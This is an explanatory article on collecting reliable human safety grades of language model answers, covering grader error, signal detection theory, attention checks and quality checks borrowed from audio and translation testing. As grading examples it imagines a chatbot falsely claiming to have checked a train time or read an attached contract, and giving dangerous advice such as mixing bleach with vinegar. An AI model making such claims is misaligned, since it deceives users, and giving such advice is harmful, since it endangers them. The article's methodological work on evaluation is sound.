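# How to get reliable human grades of language model answers for harmfulness and honesty

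## What is a safety grade, and in what ways can a grader get it wrong?

A safety grade is a person's judgement of whether a language model's answer is harmful or dishonest. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The companies that build them and the researchers who study them pay people, called graders, to judge the models' answers. Each item to be graded consists of a user's prompt and the model's answer. The grader reads the item, compares the answer with a rubric, which is the written rules and scale for judging it, and enters a grade.

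Suppose a user asks what to add to bleach to make a stronger bathroom cleaner, and the model suggests a cup of vinegar. The answer is polite, short and on topic. It is also dangerous, because bleach and vinegar together give off chlorine gas, so a grader with a rubric on physical harm should flag it. Now suppose a user asks a chatbot with no internet connection to look up the last train home, and it replies that it has just checked and the train leaves at 23:10. Even if a train does leave then, the model checked nothing, and the answer is dishonest. (Honesty is usually harder to grade than this, since the grader often cannot see what the model did.)

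### Formats and uses

In the simplest format, graders either flag an answer or pass it. In another, they rate how harmful it is on a severity scale. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a comparison of model releases in which graders used a five-level scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", with a one-line description of each level. Seventeen people produced 47,408 of these grades in the first phase, close to 2,800 each. In the third common format, graders see two answers to the same prompt and choose the safer one.

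Some projects collect all of these at once. In *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), graders marked each of two answers safe or unsafe, chose a severity level, and then said which answer was safer. For example, one prompt was a request for ways to bribe an official without leaving evidence. The answer that recommended paying through an intermediary was marked unsafe, with moderate harm. The answer that warned of the legal consequences and suggested a lawyer was marked safe and judged the safer of the two.

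Each grading format loses some information. When graders have only two options, such as safe and unsafe, a tactless joke can get the same grade as a recipe for poison. Choosing the better of two answers doesn't show whether that answer is acceptable, because both may be dangerous. A scale records degrees of severity, but graders use scales differently. Some stick to the two ends, and others to a few favourite points. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, therefore try to separate how a grader uses the scale from how the grader responds to actual severity.

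Researchers use the grades to measure models, train them and test their automatic judges. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations and found 39 to 52% fewer undesired ones from a new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 71 to 77% of the time. Ji and colleagues released labels for 265,000 prompt-answer pairs and used them to train a content filter and adjust models' behaviour. They had learned from an earlier project that manual grades stayed inconsistent even after graders were extensively trained, so they gave their graders suggestions from GPT-4.

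Human grades also serve as the answer key for testing judge models, which are language models that grade other models' answers. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models with human grades of 236 answers. A judge with a rubric written for each prompt, listing the harms to look for and the exemptions, matched the human grades on 225 answers (95.34%). With a generic prompt, it matched them on 206 (87.29%). Careless human grading of a couple of dozen answers could have hidden this net difference of 19. On the 11 answers where the better judge disagreed with the human grade, the comparison counted the human grade as correct.

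### Five reasons for a wrong grade

Suppose five graders all pass the bleach answer, so the data file shows five identical passes, but each had a different reason. Ana clicked through without reading it. Ben thought about the fumes but considered them too minor to flag. Chloe didn't know that the two liquids react. Dev knew, but the rubric's wording was "helping a user cause harm", and this user only wanted a clean bathroom. Eva believes that adults are responsible for reading the label on a bottle of bleach, and that a chatbot does no wrong by answering the question it was asked.

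*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sorts disagreement between graders into operational failures (people misunderstand the task or carry it out badly), ambiguity in the policy, and differences in values. It recommends training and quality control for operational failures, a clearer policy for ambiguity, and deliberation about whose views to include for differences in values. This division is sound, but "operational failure" is too broad a category for choosing a check, because it covers Ana, Ben and Chloe, who need different treatment.

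Ana's problem is inattention. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who skimmed answers and matched keywords. They tended to trust fluent, well-structured text, and their scores stayed mostly positive even when an answer was biased, contradictory or out of date. An organiser who finds a grader doing this should have someone else redo the items and should look for any incentive to rush, such as a fee per item.

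Some of those evaluators may have read closely but, like Chloe, lacked the knowledge to see a contradiction. Telling Chloe to concentrate won't help. The organiser has to recruit someone who knows the subject, as OpenAI did with its clinicians, or supply the facts with the item.

Ben's threshold is too high, so he flags an answer only when it seems very bad to him. Experts' thresholds differ too. For *VetScore* (2026), veterinary students and practitioners rated how much harm individual claims could do, and a statistical model estimated each claim's harm potential and each grader's severity on a common scale. The graders' thresholds differed substantially. *VetScore* attributes this to graders using the scale in different ways, and found little sign of inconsistent scoring. Discarding a grader like Ben would therefore waste good judgement. The natural remedy is feedback on examples with agreed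 grades. Incentives may also help. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which covers the labelling of social media posts, cites psychological research in which labellers moved their thresholds when given a reason to.

Dev's problem is in the rubric. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two trainee clinical psychologists label 19 user messages, including whether a rule about crisis hotlines applied to each. They disagreed on four messages, all because of two questions of definition that one of the clinicians later settled in writing. Under the finished rules, for example, "I can't take it anymore" signals a crisis when it refers to the person's life, but not when it refers to a breakup. Retraining the clinicians could not have resolved their disagreements until someone had made those decisions.

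The same thing happens with model answers. In the DICES dataset, 123 people graded each of 350 conversations. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a small set of readable rules to each person's grades and compared them with rules fitted to experts' grades. Some graders flagged answers in which the model changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy was unclear about whether changing the subject was enough. Others judged the whole exchange instead of just the answer, so they flagged conversations in which the user was offensive but the model behaved well. The researchers class this as an operational failure and recommend clearer instructions, which will help graders who misread the instructions but do little for those who skipped them.

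Eva sincerely holds different values. In one DICES conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the model replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial graders tended to call this unsafe, while older graders were more likely to accept it. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) say in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that no universally valid definition of harmfulness exists, and note that a widely used set of "harmful" prompts includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disagreement among mental health experts to the frameworks and norms they bring to the task.

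The right response to Eva depends on the job she took. Mishra and colleagues contrast trained raters, who apply prescribed guidelines, with crowd raters, who report their own perception of harm. If the organiser hired Eva to apply a rubric, she should apply it and take her objection to whoever wrote it. If the organiser asked for her opinion, her pass correctly records it, and the organiser still has to decide how to weigh it against other people's. Dev's case can also be hard to separate from Eva's, as Oesterling and colleagues concede, because clarifying a vague policy often means taking a side in a dispute about values.

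### Telling discrimination from threshold

An organiser who already knows the correct grades for a set of items can use arithmetic to distinguish Ben's kind of error from some of the others. The set might contain 100 harmful answers and 100 acceptable ones. The hit rate is the share of harmful answers that a grader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable answers that the grader flags.

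| | Harmful answers flagged (of 100) | Acceptable answers flagged (of 100) | Correct grades (of 200) | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Grader B | 95 | 40 | 155 | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| Grader C | 60 | 5 | 155 | 1.9 | +0.7 |

Grader A is guessing. Grader B catches nearly all the harmful answers but raises many false alarms. Grader C rarely flags a harmless answer but misses 40 harmful ones. The last two columns, which come from signal detection theory, show that B and C can both tell harmful answers from harmless ones despite these errors.

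The theory dates from the 1940s and 1950s and found early use in the study of radar signals. It assumes that each item gives the grader some amount of evidence of harm, and that the grader flags the item when the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence from acceptable answers forms one bell curve and the evidence from harmful answers forms another, further along the same line. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The threshold is the point where the grader cuts the line. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, with H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate:

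d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. For B, d′ is 1.64 − (−0.25), and for C it is 0.25 − (−1.64). Both are about 1.9, so B and C tell harmful answers from acceptable ones equally well. They differ only in c, which measures how far the threshold is from the midpoint between the two curves. B is quick to flag answers, with a c of about −0.7, and C is slow to flag them, with a c of about +0.7.

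The difference matters a great deal when the grades become a published figure. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. B flags 95 of the harmful answers and 360 of the harmless ones, 455 in all. C flags 60 harmful answers and 45 harmless ones, 105 in all, which is close to the true count only because C's 40 misses nearly cancel its 45 false alarms. Now suppose the developer halves the number of harmful answers to 50 in 1,000. If C graded the old model and B grades the new one, the count rises from 105 to about 428, and the developer reports a fourfold increase in harm.

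Experiments on people support treating the two quantities separately. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that changing the payoffs for hits and false alarms shifts a person's threshold without changing their ability to perceive the signal. So there is reason to hope that feedback can move B and C towards a common standard, though it will not improve Chloe's knowledge of chemistry.

*Fairness On The Ground* acknowledges that the method has limits. The two bell curves are an assumption, and they fit badly when the items fall into three groups: plainly bad, plainly fine and truly ambiguous. A batch full of easy messages like "Happy birthday!" will give any grader a low false-alarm rate, so comparisons are fair only between people who graded the same items. A low d′ can also have several causes. If B reads half the items and guesses at the other half, the hit rate falls to 72.5%, the false-alarm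 rate rises to 45% and d′ drops to about 0.7. A conscientious grader who finds the items too difficult could produce the same numbers. So could someone like Eva, because "harmful" here means whatever the organiser's answer key marks as harmful.

### Reliability and validity

Grades are reliable if the same item gets the same grade from one occasion to the next or from one grader to another. B and C's grades would be reliable, for example, if both regraded the 200 answers next month and flagged the same ones. Grades are valid if they measure harm or honesty and not something else. A grader who flagged every answer of more than 300 words would be perfectly reliable, but the grades would measure length. Two graders who know no chemistry will agree on the bleach answer every time, but their agreement doesn't show that they graded it correctly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) states the general rule that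 reliability is necessary but not sufficient. The usual agreement statistics, such as chance-corrected agreement and the intraclass correlation, measure only reliability.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, show that scoring methods can each be consistent and still disagree widely. They took five safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts with a scoring method attached, and applied every scoring method to the same answers from 13 models on every prompt set. On one prompt set, the share of answers scored unsafe was 97% under a method that counted almost any reply as unsafe, about 45%, 35% and 29% under three others, and 12% under one that required specific harmful details. The scorers were judge models, so human fatigue or haste did not cause the differences. The design does not separate the effect of the rubric from that of the judge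 model, but it does show that the five methods defined "unsafe" differently in practice.

Their results also suggest that validity depends on the kind of harm. Different benchmarks ranked the 13 models similarly for fraud, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, but much less so for privacy (0.29). A benchmark's privacy ranking resembled its own rankings for other harms (0.69) far more than it resembled other benchmarks' privacy rankings, so it is doubtful that they were all measuring privacy.

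Such weaknesses are common. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found recurring problems that undermine the claims built on them; only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that the field has not specified "safety" well enough, and that apparent improvements are hard to distinguish from noise. Some of that noise comes from small samples. Beyer and colleagues point out that common sets of harmful prompts hold only 100 to 500 items, and that if 75 of 150 attempts to provoke a harmful answer succeed, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 42 to 58%. A larger set of prompts would narrow that range, but graders B and C would still differ by 35 percentage points on any model they both grade.

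## What do attention checks catch, and what do they miss?

An attention check is an item or question that anyone who reads it will get right. Organisers use these checks to find graders like Ana, who passed the bleach answer without reading it. Survey researchers developed the method, and most of the evidence on how well it works comes from questionnaires.

### From questionnaires to model answers

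Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, gave students a question about sports and a set of sports to click on. The text above the question included an instruction to ignore the sports and click the title instead. Of the 213 students, 46% missed this instruction. The researchers attributed this to satisficing, or settling for the first acceptable answer to save effort.

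The same students had already said what they would pay for a cold soda on a hot beach. The question differed by only a few words, with the soda coming from a fancy resort for some students and a run-down grocery store for others. Across all the students, this difference had no measurable effect. Among those who passed the check, the average price was $3.04 for the resort and $2.05 for the store. In a second experiment, the 50 students (of 144) who failed had to retry the check until they passed, and they then offered $3.23 for the resort and $2.13 for the store. So the students who failed seem to have been ordinary people who hadn't been reading. The first experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the difference in how the wording affected students who passed and students who failed could have been chance.

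An organiser might bury an instruction deep in the rubric that tells graders to type "maple" in the first comment box. Graders who comply have read the rubric once, but they may still skim the answers.

A more common check is an instruction to give a specific response. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), people labelled posts about well-being in bundles of 30, and three posts in each bundle came with an instruction to choose a particular label. For *ConVAWG* (2026), a project on machine-written dialogues about violence against women and girls, people had to find a quoted line and tick the box beside it. These checks are easy to write, and nobody can dispute the right response. But each *ConVAWG* check began with "ATTENTION CHECK" in capitals, so a grader could have watched for the capitals and skimmed the rest.

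Psychologists also use absurd statements, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns", and expect attentive people to disagree. A grading form could include the statement "The model's answer is in Latin".

The last kind is the in-content check, an answer written to deserve an obvious grade. It looks like any other item, so the grader has to read it to grade it correctly. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) compares these checks with instructed ones in an experiment.

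Survey evidence also favours checks on content. In *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?*, Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2025) pooled 66 online data collections with 194,433 respondents and measured how much more strongly an experiment affected people who passed a check than people who failed it. The difference was largest (0.08) for questions about the scenario people had just read. It was 0.04 for direct instructions to pick a certain option, and zero for instructions buried in a long text, the type that Oppenheimer and colleagues had made popular.

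### Damaged answers in *Play Favorites*

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) describes a full set of in-content checks. The Amazon Web Services team needed human grades as a comparison to test whether judge models favour their own answers. Trained in-house graders rated 5,364 answers on six dimensions, including completeness, conciseness and logical correctness, with three graders for each answer.

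To make the checks, the team damaged spare answers in three ways. It paired some with the wrong prompt, reversed the word order within each sentence of others, and deleted up to a third of the characters from the rest. The team expected each check to get a low rating on particular dimensions. Forms with several scales need this distinction because an answer to the wrong question doesn't help the user, but its reasoning may still be sound. A grader who rates such an answer low for helpfulness and high for logic has read it well.

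The team removed any grader who repeatedly failed the attention checks and had other graders redo their work. In the final dataset, accuracy on the checks averaged over 97%. That figure should be high because the worst performers had already been removed, and it doesn't show how many people failed along the way.

Agreement on the ordinary items was much weaker. All three graders gave the same rating 81% of the time, but chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28. Most of the answers were good, so ratings bunched at the top of the scales, where graders often match by chance. Grading most of the 5,364 answers meant telling a good answer from a slightly better one, which is far harder than spotting a reversed sentence.

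The Amazon team also left out potentially harmful prompts. For safety grading, its three kinds of damage would not be enough, because an answer with a third of its letters missing is useless without being harmful. An organiser would have to write checks such as these:

- A parent asks how to get a toddler to sleep, and the model recommends half an adult sleeping pill. (Harmful.)
- A user asks how long to boil an egg, and the model says about eight minutes. (Acceptable.)
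- A user asks for comments on an attached contract. The model says that it cannot open attachments, and in the next sentence says that it has read the contract and found no problems. (Dishonest.)

Attention checks are worth trying first on people known to be careful, because organisers can misjudge what is obvious. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers paid almost £800 for crowdworkers to grade summaries. They screened the workers, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing a check designed to be simple and visible, but only 24% passed. Two language models also passed, so a pass does not prove that a person did the work. The researchers concluded that crowdworkers are unsuited to tasks with long texts and subjective judgements. Length probably did matter, since *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths* (Rettig and Blom, 2024) varied the length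 of survey questions and found that attention was closely linked to it. Passing a check in a two-line answer is therefore weak evidence that a grader finishes the 600-word ones.

### Setting the pass mark

Suppose an organiser hides five checks among the ordinary items, each with two possible grades. A grader who guesses has a 50% chance of passing each check and a 0.5⁵, or 3%, chance of passing all five. A skimmer who reads 80% of the items and guesses at the rest has a 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9 chance of passing each check and a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of passing all five. A careful grader who is right 98% of the time has a 0.98⁵, or 90%, chance of passing all five, and so fails at least one check 10% of the time.

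| Grader | Right on each check | Passes all 5 | Passes at least 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 50% | 3% | 19% |
| Skimmer | 90% | 59% | 92% |
| Careful grader | 98% | 90% | 99.6% |

In a team of 90 careful graders and 10 skimmers, requiring a perfect score on five checks would reject about nine careful graders and four skimmers, so about two thirds of those rejected would be careful. If the rule allows one slip, almost no careful grader fails, but about nine of the ten skimmers also pass. Five checks can expose guessers, but no pass mark will separate skimmers from careful graders. The organiser should therefore allow one slip, look more closely at anyone who makes one, and add up each grader's results across batches.

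Some published rules are stricter or looser than they look. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, required graders to score at least 80% on the attention checks. One person saw three checks in the qualifying test, got two right (67%) and was excluded. With three checks, only a perfect score meets the 80% threshold, and a careful grader will miss it about 6% of the time. Each check dictated the answers to two yes/no questions, so a guesser had a 25% chance of passing one check and a less than 2% chance of passing all three. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* discarded a person's labels for a bundle only if they failed at least two of three checks. A guesser would pass under that rule half the time if there were two labels to choose from, and about 10% of the time if there were five.

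In *ConVAWG*, anyone who failed more than two attention checks could be excluded from the analysis. Limiting the number of failures instead of the share is fair only if everyone sees a similar number of checks. A careful grader who fails 2% of checks will have failed three after about 150, and the most productive graders will reach that point soonest.

These calculations treat each check as an independent draw, but a person's attention varies over time. In *Comparing Types of Attentiveness Measures*, Lundmark, Silber and colleagues (2023) gave members of a Swedish online panel one check early in a questionnaire and another near the end. Of those who passed the first check, 86% passed the second, compared with 74% of those who failed the first. The two checks were often of different kinds, which weakens the link between the results, but a single failure is a poor predictor of how a person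 will behave half an hour later.

### Attentive people who fail

Careful people can fail real checks far more often than the 2% in the example. In a German panel that Lundmark, Silber and colleagues also studied, 33.4% of respondents failed a check that told them to answer "strongly disagree" to the statement "I am an attentive person", whatever their true opinion. Only 2.2% failed to work out 2 + 3, so carelessness can hardly explain most of the failures on the first check.

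Part of the problem is that the instruction contradicts the question. An attentive person who has just been told to answer a survey truthfully has to say that they are not attentive. Pass rates in the Swedish panel rose by about 22 percentage points when researchers removed such contradictions. A note telling a grader to mark a harmless answer "unsafe" has the same defect, because the rubric calls for a different grade. In-content checks avoid this because the grade that follows the rubric also passes the check.

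Other people understand the instruction but refuse to follow it. *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions* (Silber, Roßmann and Gummer, 2022) estimates that 61% of those who failed its check did so deliberately. Some respondents found checks controlling or annoying, and more passed when the researchers gave an understandable reason for the check. In the German panel, only 18% of those who failed the "strongly disagree" instruction admitted to ignoring it on purpose, so the true share is very uncertain. It may well be lower among paid graders, who can lose work by refusing.

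Careful people can also fail checks that use absurd statements. Curran and Hauser (2019) had people explain their answers to such items aloud, and some gave valid reasons for answers scored as wrong. The problem was much worse for some items than for others, and statements researchers had developed as attention checks worked better than improvised ones. Careful graders could likewise fail a badly written safety check. If the model's answer recommends eating gravel for breakfast, a grader may read it as a joke and mark it safe.

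*Attention checks and how to use them* (Muszyński, 2023) reviews this literature and advises against hiding an instruction in a long block of text. It recommends using several checks that participants cannot easily recognise, along with other signs of inattention such as response times, and looking carefully at all of a person's data before excluding them.

### Runs of identical grades

One of those other signs is straight-lining, giving the same answer to item after item. The organiser can look for it at no expense and without graders noticing. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), people answered yes or no for each of 20 texts. The researchers kept everyone who passed the planned checks, then repeated the main analysis without those who had answered all "yes" or all "no". This is a sensible use of the sign because it shows whether the result depends on these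 people without assuming they were careless.

Whether a long run of identical grades is suspicious depends on the answers being graded. If half of the answers in a batch are harmful, the chance that 20 in a row are acceptable is about one in a million. If 90% are acceptable, the chance is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so an attentive grader will often produce such a run. Modern chatbots give mostly acceptable answers, so long runs of "acceptable" grades are normal. An organiser can fix this by spreading clearly harmful answers through the batch. The batch also needs clearly acceptable answers, because a grader who flags everything will get every harmful check right.

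Careless graders can also avoid leaving long runs of the same answer. Kay (2025) describes "bandlining", in which people cycle through a few neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", so that nobody flags them. People who click at random leave few long runs either. Goldammer and colleagues (2020) asked participants to respond carelessly and concluded that measures of excessive sameness did not detect them. Wiernik objected that the instructions had only encouraged random answering, so the experiment never tested the measures on the repetitive answering they are meant to catch. The objection seems right, which is a reason to use attention checks to catch random clickers and run lengths to catch people who press one button.

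In safety grading, the *DICES Dataset* (2023) similarly flagged suspect graders by combining the time they took with a qualitative review of their work.

### Do checks change the grading, or the result?

Oppenheimer and colleagues saw no backlash from participants, and their forced retries turned careless readers into careful ones. Simply including a check does less. *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys* (Gummer, Roßmann and Silber, 2021) found that it neither improved nor worsened later answers. A warning may not help much either. *Surviving the screens* (Blatte and Schaffner, 2026) looked at people in a large American political survey who had supported both more police and fewer police. Some of them saw a message that pointed out the contradiction and asked if they had meant it, but unlike Oppenheimer's participants, they could continue without fixing anything.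 On a later pair of opposed statements about abortion, 33% of those who saw the message contradicted themselves again, compared with 35% of those who didn't.

Trick questions may change how people answer later questions. Hauser and Schwarz, in *It’s a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on “Tricky” Tasks*, argue that an instruction hidden in a question teaches people to expect more traps, so they think harder about later questions that look tricky. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate*, found no such change in ordinary survey questions. Grading a model's answer for hidden harm is probably closer to the tricky tasks. A grader who has just fallen into a trap might flag more harmless answers as harmful, though neither study tested graders.

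The evidence on whether to remove people who fail attention checks is mixed. In the 66 data collections that Lundmark and colleagues pooled, 40% of respondents failed. Dropping them raised the average experimental effect only from 0.05 to 0.06. The number of significant effects stayed at 57, with two gained and two lost, and 22 effects were significant even among the people who had failed. Gummer and colleagues likewise found that people who failed were more likely to rush and to give the same answer to question after question, yet excluding them did not change the conclusions. But *Attention! Do We Really Need Attention Checks?* (2024) reports five experiments on repeated choices, with 1,519 participants, in which the results of three earlier laboratory studies were reproduced only among people who passed a simple check.

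A few careless respondents distort results most when the thing being counted is rare. Between 4 and 6% of Blatte and Schaffner's respondents contradicted themselves on a given pair of statements, even though the polling firm had already removed people who rushed or gave the same answer to too many questions in a row. The contradictory respondents barely affected the overall results, but they were heavily overrepresented among the 839 people who ticked a box saying they were transgender, probably because some ticked it by mistake. In that group, Biden's lead over Trump was 59 points with the contradictory respondents included and 69 points without them.

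Harmful answers from a modern model are also rare. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and that 98% of the grades come from perfect graders and 2% from people who flip a coin. The perfect graders flag 1% of answers and the coin-flippers flag 50%, so the measured rate of harm is (0.98 × 1%) + (0.02 × 50%), or 1.98%, almost double the true rate. Safety teams therefore have more reason to screen graders than the survey averages suggest.

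### Why a pass says nothing about threshold or knowledge

Graders B and C from the earlier table differ only in their thresholds, and an attention check will not reveal the difference. If the bell curve for acceptable answers peaks at 0 on the scale of evidence, the curve for harmful answers peaks at 1.9, B's threshold is about 0.25 and C's is about 1.65. A check that uses an obviously harmful answer, like the sleeping pill for a toddler, might sit at 4. That is far above both thresholds, so B flags such checks more than 99.9% of the time and C about 99% of the time. Both would still look like excellent graders if the organiser added more of these checks.

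A check could separate B from C only if it fell between their thresholds, where careful people disagree. It would then no longer be an attention check, because graders could read it carefully and still get it wrong.

The same reasoning applies to knowledge and values. Chloe, who didn't know that bleach and vinegar react, will still flag the sleeping pill answer, because she doesn't need to know any chemistry to do so. If the organiser used the bleach answer as a check, she would fail it and look like Ana, who never read it. Eva, who thinks that adults should read the label, agrees that toddlers should be protected. Her values differ from the organiser's only on the items that attention checks leave out.

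One applicant for the job of labelling TikTok comments for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* passed the attention checks. Their chance-corrected agreement with the others on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively averaged 0.13, barely better than guessing. The organisers excluded the applicant. The checks had shown that the applicant was reading, but not whether the low agreement came from an unusual threshold for calling a portrayal negative, a misunderstanding of the question or a sincere difference of opinion.

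## How does grading written answers differ from rating sound, images or translations?

Tests of sound equipment and translation software include checks on more than whether graders are paying attention. Sound engineers hide an unaltered copy of the original recording among the clips and look at the score it gets. Translation researchers hide damaged sentences and exact repeats. Safety grading can use only some of these checks, because a chatbot's answer has no original to compare it with, and damaging its wording does not make it harmful.

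### The hidden original in a sound test

The sound test is called MUSHRA, short for "multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor". Broadcasters use it to measure how much a method of compressing or transmitting sound degrades its quality. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications standards, sets the rules and lists the 2015 version, *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems*, as in force.

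In a test of eight systems, the listener can play the original recording, clearly labelled, and eleven unlabelled versions of the same passage. Eight of these come from the systems and one is the original again. The other two, called anchors, are copies that engineers have deliberately degraded by filtering out high frequencies. One keeps only the frequencies below 3.5 kHz and sounds muffled, like an old telephone line. The other keeps those below 7 kHz and sounds better, though still dull. The listener switches freely between all twelve and gives each unlabelled version a score from 0 to 100.

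Afterwards the engineers exclude anyone who rated the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the items. They also exclude anyone who rated the 7 kHz anchor above 90 on more than 15% of the items, because a listener who gave everything the top score would pass the first rule.

ITU suggests about 1.5 passages for each system, so a test of eight systems needs 12. Since 15% of 12 is 1.8, a listener can score the hidden original below 90 on one passage without being excluded, but not on two. Someone who sets the sliders at random will score it 90 or more about one time in ten, and has practically no chance of doing so on at least 11 of the 12 passages. In the smallest test ITU allows, with five passages, a listener is excluded for scoring it below 90 even once.

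The rule works because an identical copy has only one right score. ITU's instructions tell listeners that the original is among the clips, so at least one clip must get 100. Taste and severity can't justify a lower score for the copy, because it sounds the same as the original. A listener who scores it at 70 was either careless or unable to tell the original from a damaged version, so their other scores are of little use.

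ITU also protects listeners from being excluded because of a bad item. If more than 25% of them rate the 7 kHz anchor above 90 on a passage, the filter probably did little damage to that passage, and no listener should be excluded for that rating. Safety organisers can copy this rule unchanged. When more than 25% of graders fail the same check, the organiser should examine the check before blaming the graders.

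Television engineers rate pictures on the same 0–100 scale, and they can also compare a compressed picture with the original.

### Voices that differ without being worse

The logic fails when the thing being tested is not a copy. A computer voice reading a sentence aloud produces another reading, not a damaged version of a person's reading. It can pause or raise its pitch in different places without being any worse.

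Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, tested three synthetic voices in Hindi and Tamil, in a project that gathered 246,000 ratings from 492 listeners. In the standard MUSHRA test, the human recordings averaged 84 in Hindi and 85 in Tamil, while the best synthetic voices averaged 68 and 71. Fifteen listeners in each language also compared each voice directly with the human recording, without knowing which was which, on a scale from −3 to +3. In Hindi, the best synthetic voice scored −0.10, almost level with the human. In Tamil, listeners preferred one synthetic voice to the human by 0.24, although it had scored 14 points lower than the human in the MUSHRA test.

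The researchers think listeners were scoring how closely each voice resembled the labelled recording. When they repeated the test without the label, the gap between the human recording and the best synthetic voice shrank from 13.8 points to 2.1 in Tamil and from 16.5 to 7.6 in Hindi. The Hindi anchor also supports this explanation. It was a degraded copy of the human recording, but it scored 71, higher than any synthetic voice, probably because it kept the speaker's intonation.

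Varadhan and colleagues therefore also doubt the exclusion rule. A listener who gives the human recording 80 may have noticed the speaker sounds a little flat. As the researchers made the rule stricter, the ranking of the voices stayed the same, but the human recording's average rose and the synthetic voices' averages fell. The rise is partly automatic, since the rule removes listeners who scored the recording low. The fall is more worrying because it suggests the rule favours listeners who penalise any difference from the original.

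The rule is fair when listeners rate how close a clip is to the original, because an identical copy must get 100. It can be unfair when they rate how natural a voice sounds, because a listener can honestly give a human recording 80. Safety grading is like rating naturalness, since graders judge a quality of the answer rather than its closeness to an original.

### Damaged and repeated translations

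Translation researchers have long had to manage without a single right score, because a sentence can have several good translations. In direct assessment, a method that spread through the field's annual competition from 2016, a grader sees a machine translation beside the source sentence or a human translation and moves a slider from 0 to 100 to show how well the machine translation conveys the meaning. Because one grader may give 70 to a translation that another would give 85, Yvette Graham and colleagues proposed in *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone* (2017) to count graders as reliable if they are consistent with their own earlier scores, whether or not they agree with experts.

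To measure this, the organiser shows some translations twice, unchanged. For others, the organiser adds a damaged copy in which random words replace some of the real ones. Here is how three imaginary graders might score one translation and its two copies:

| Grader | Translation | Exact repeat | Gap | Damaged copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 55 | 52 | 3 | 20 | 35 |
| Lenient | 92 | 95 | 3 | 60 | 32 |
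| Random | 71 | 30 | 41 | 64 | 7 |

The harsh and lenient graders disagree about every score, but each gave the repeat nearly the same score as the original and the damaged copy a much lower one. One translation is too little evidence, so the organiser collects many of these gaps between the original's score and the score of its repeat or damaged copy, then applies the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. The test ranks all of a grader's gaps by size and gives the probability that the gaps for damaged copies would rank at least this high if the damage had made no difference to the grader's scores. The grader passes if that probability is below 5%.

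The test needs enough gaps of each kind. With three of each, the three largest will all belong to damaged copies by luck one time in 20, so no rater can get below 5%. With four of each, the chance is one in 70, and with ten, one in 184,756. About one in 20 raters who click at random will still pass, however many gaps there are.

Researchers usually deal with severity afterwards, by converting each score x into a standard score:

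z = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the grader's average score and σ is the standard deviation of the grader's scores. The harsh grader's 55 and the lenient grader's 92 might both become +0.5. This is fine for a competition, where the organisers only want to know which system is better, but unsuitable for a safety count. Graders B and C, in the earlier example, flagged 455 and 105 of the same 1,000 answers. Standardising their grades would set both averages to zero, so the developer could no longer tell from the grades how many answers were flagged.

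Some translation projects do set a fixed standard. *Expanding FLORES+ Benchmark for more Low-Resource Settings* (2024), on translation from Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, mixed in incorrect translations and counted it as a mistake when a grader scored one of these above 34. An emoji on the screen changed as a grader's share of mistakes rose. This works because harsh and lenient graders agree that a plainly wrong translation is wrong.

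### How much work the checks throw out

The amount of discarded work varies greatly with the kind of grader. In *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019), 131 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, produced 13,214 assessments, but only half came from workers who passed the checks. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) describes a programme that uses bilingual graders instead of crowd workers. It permanently removes any grader who fails its checks and discards their latest grades.

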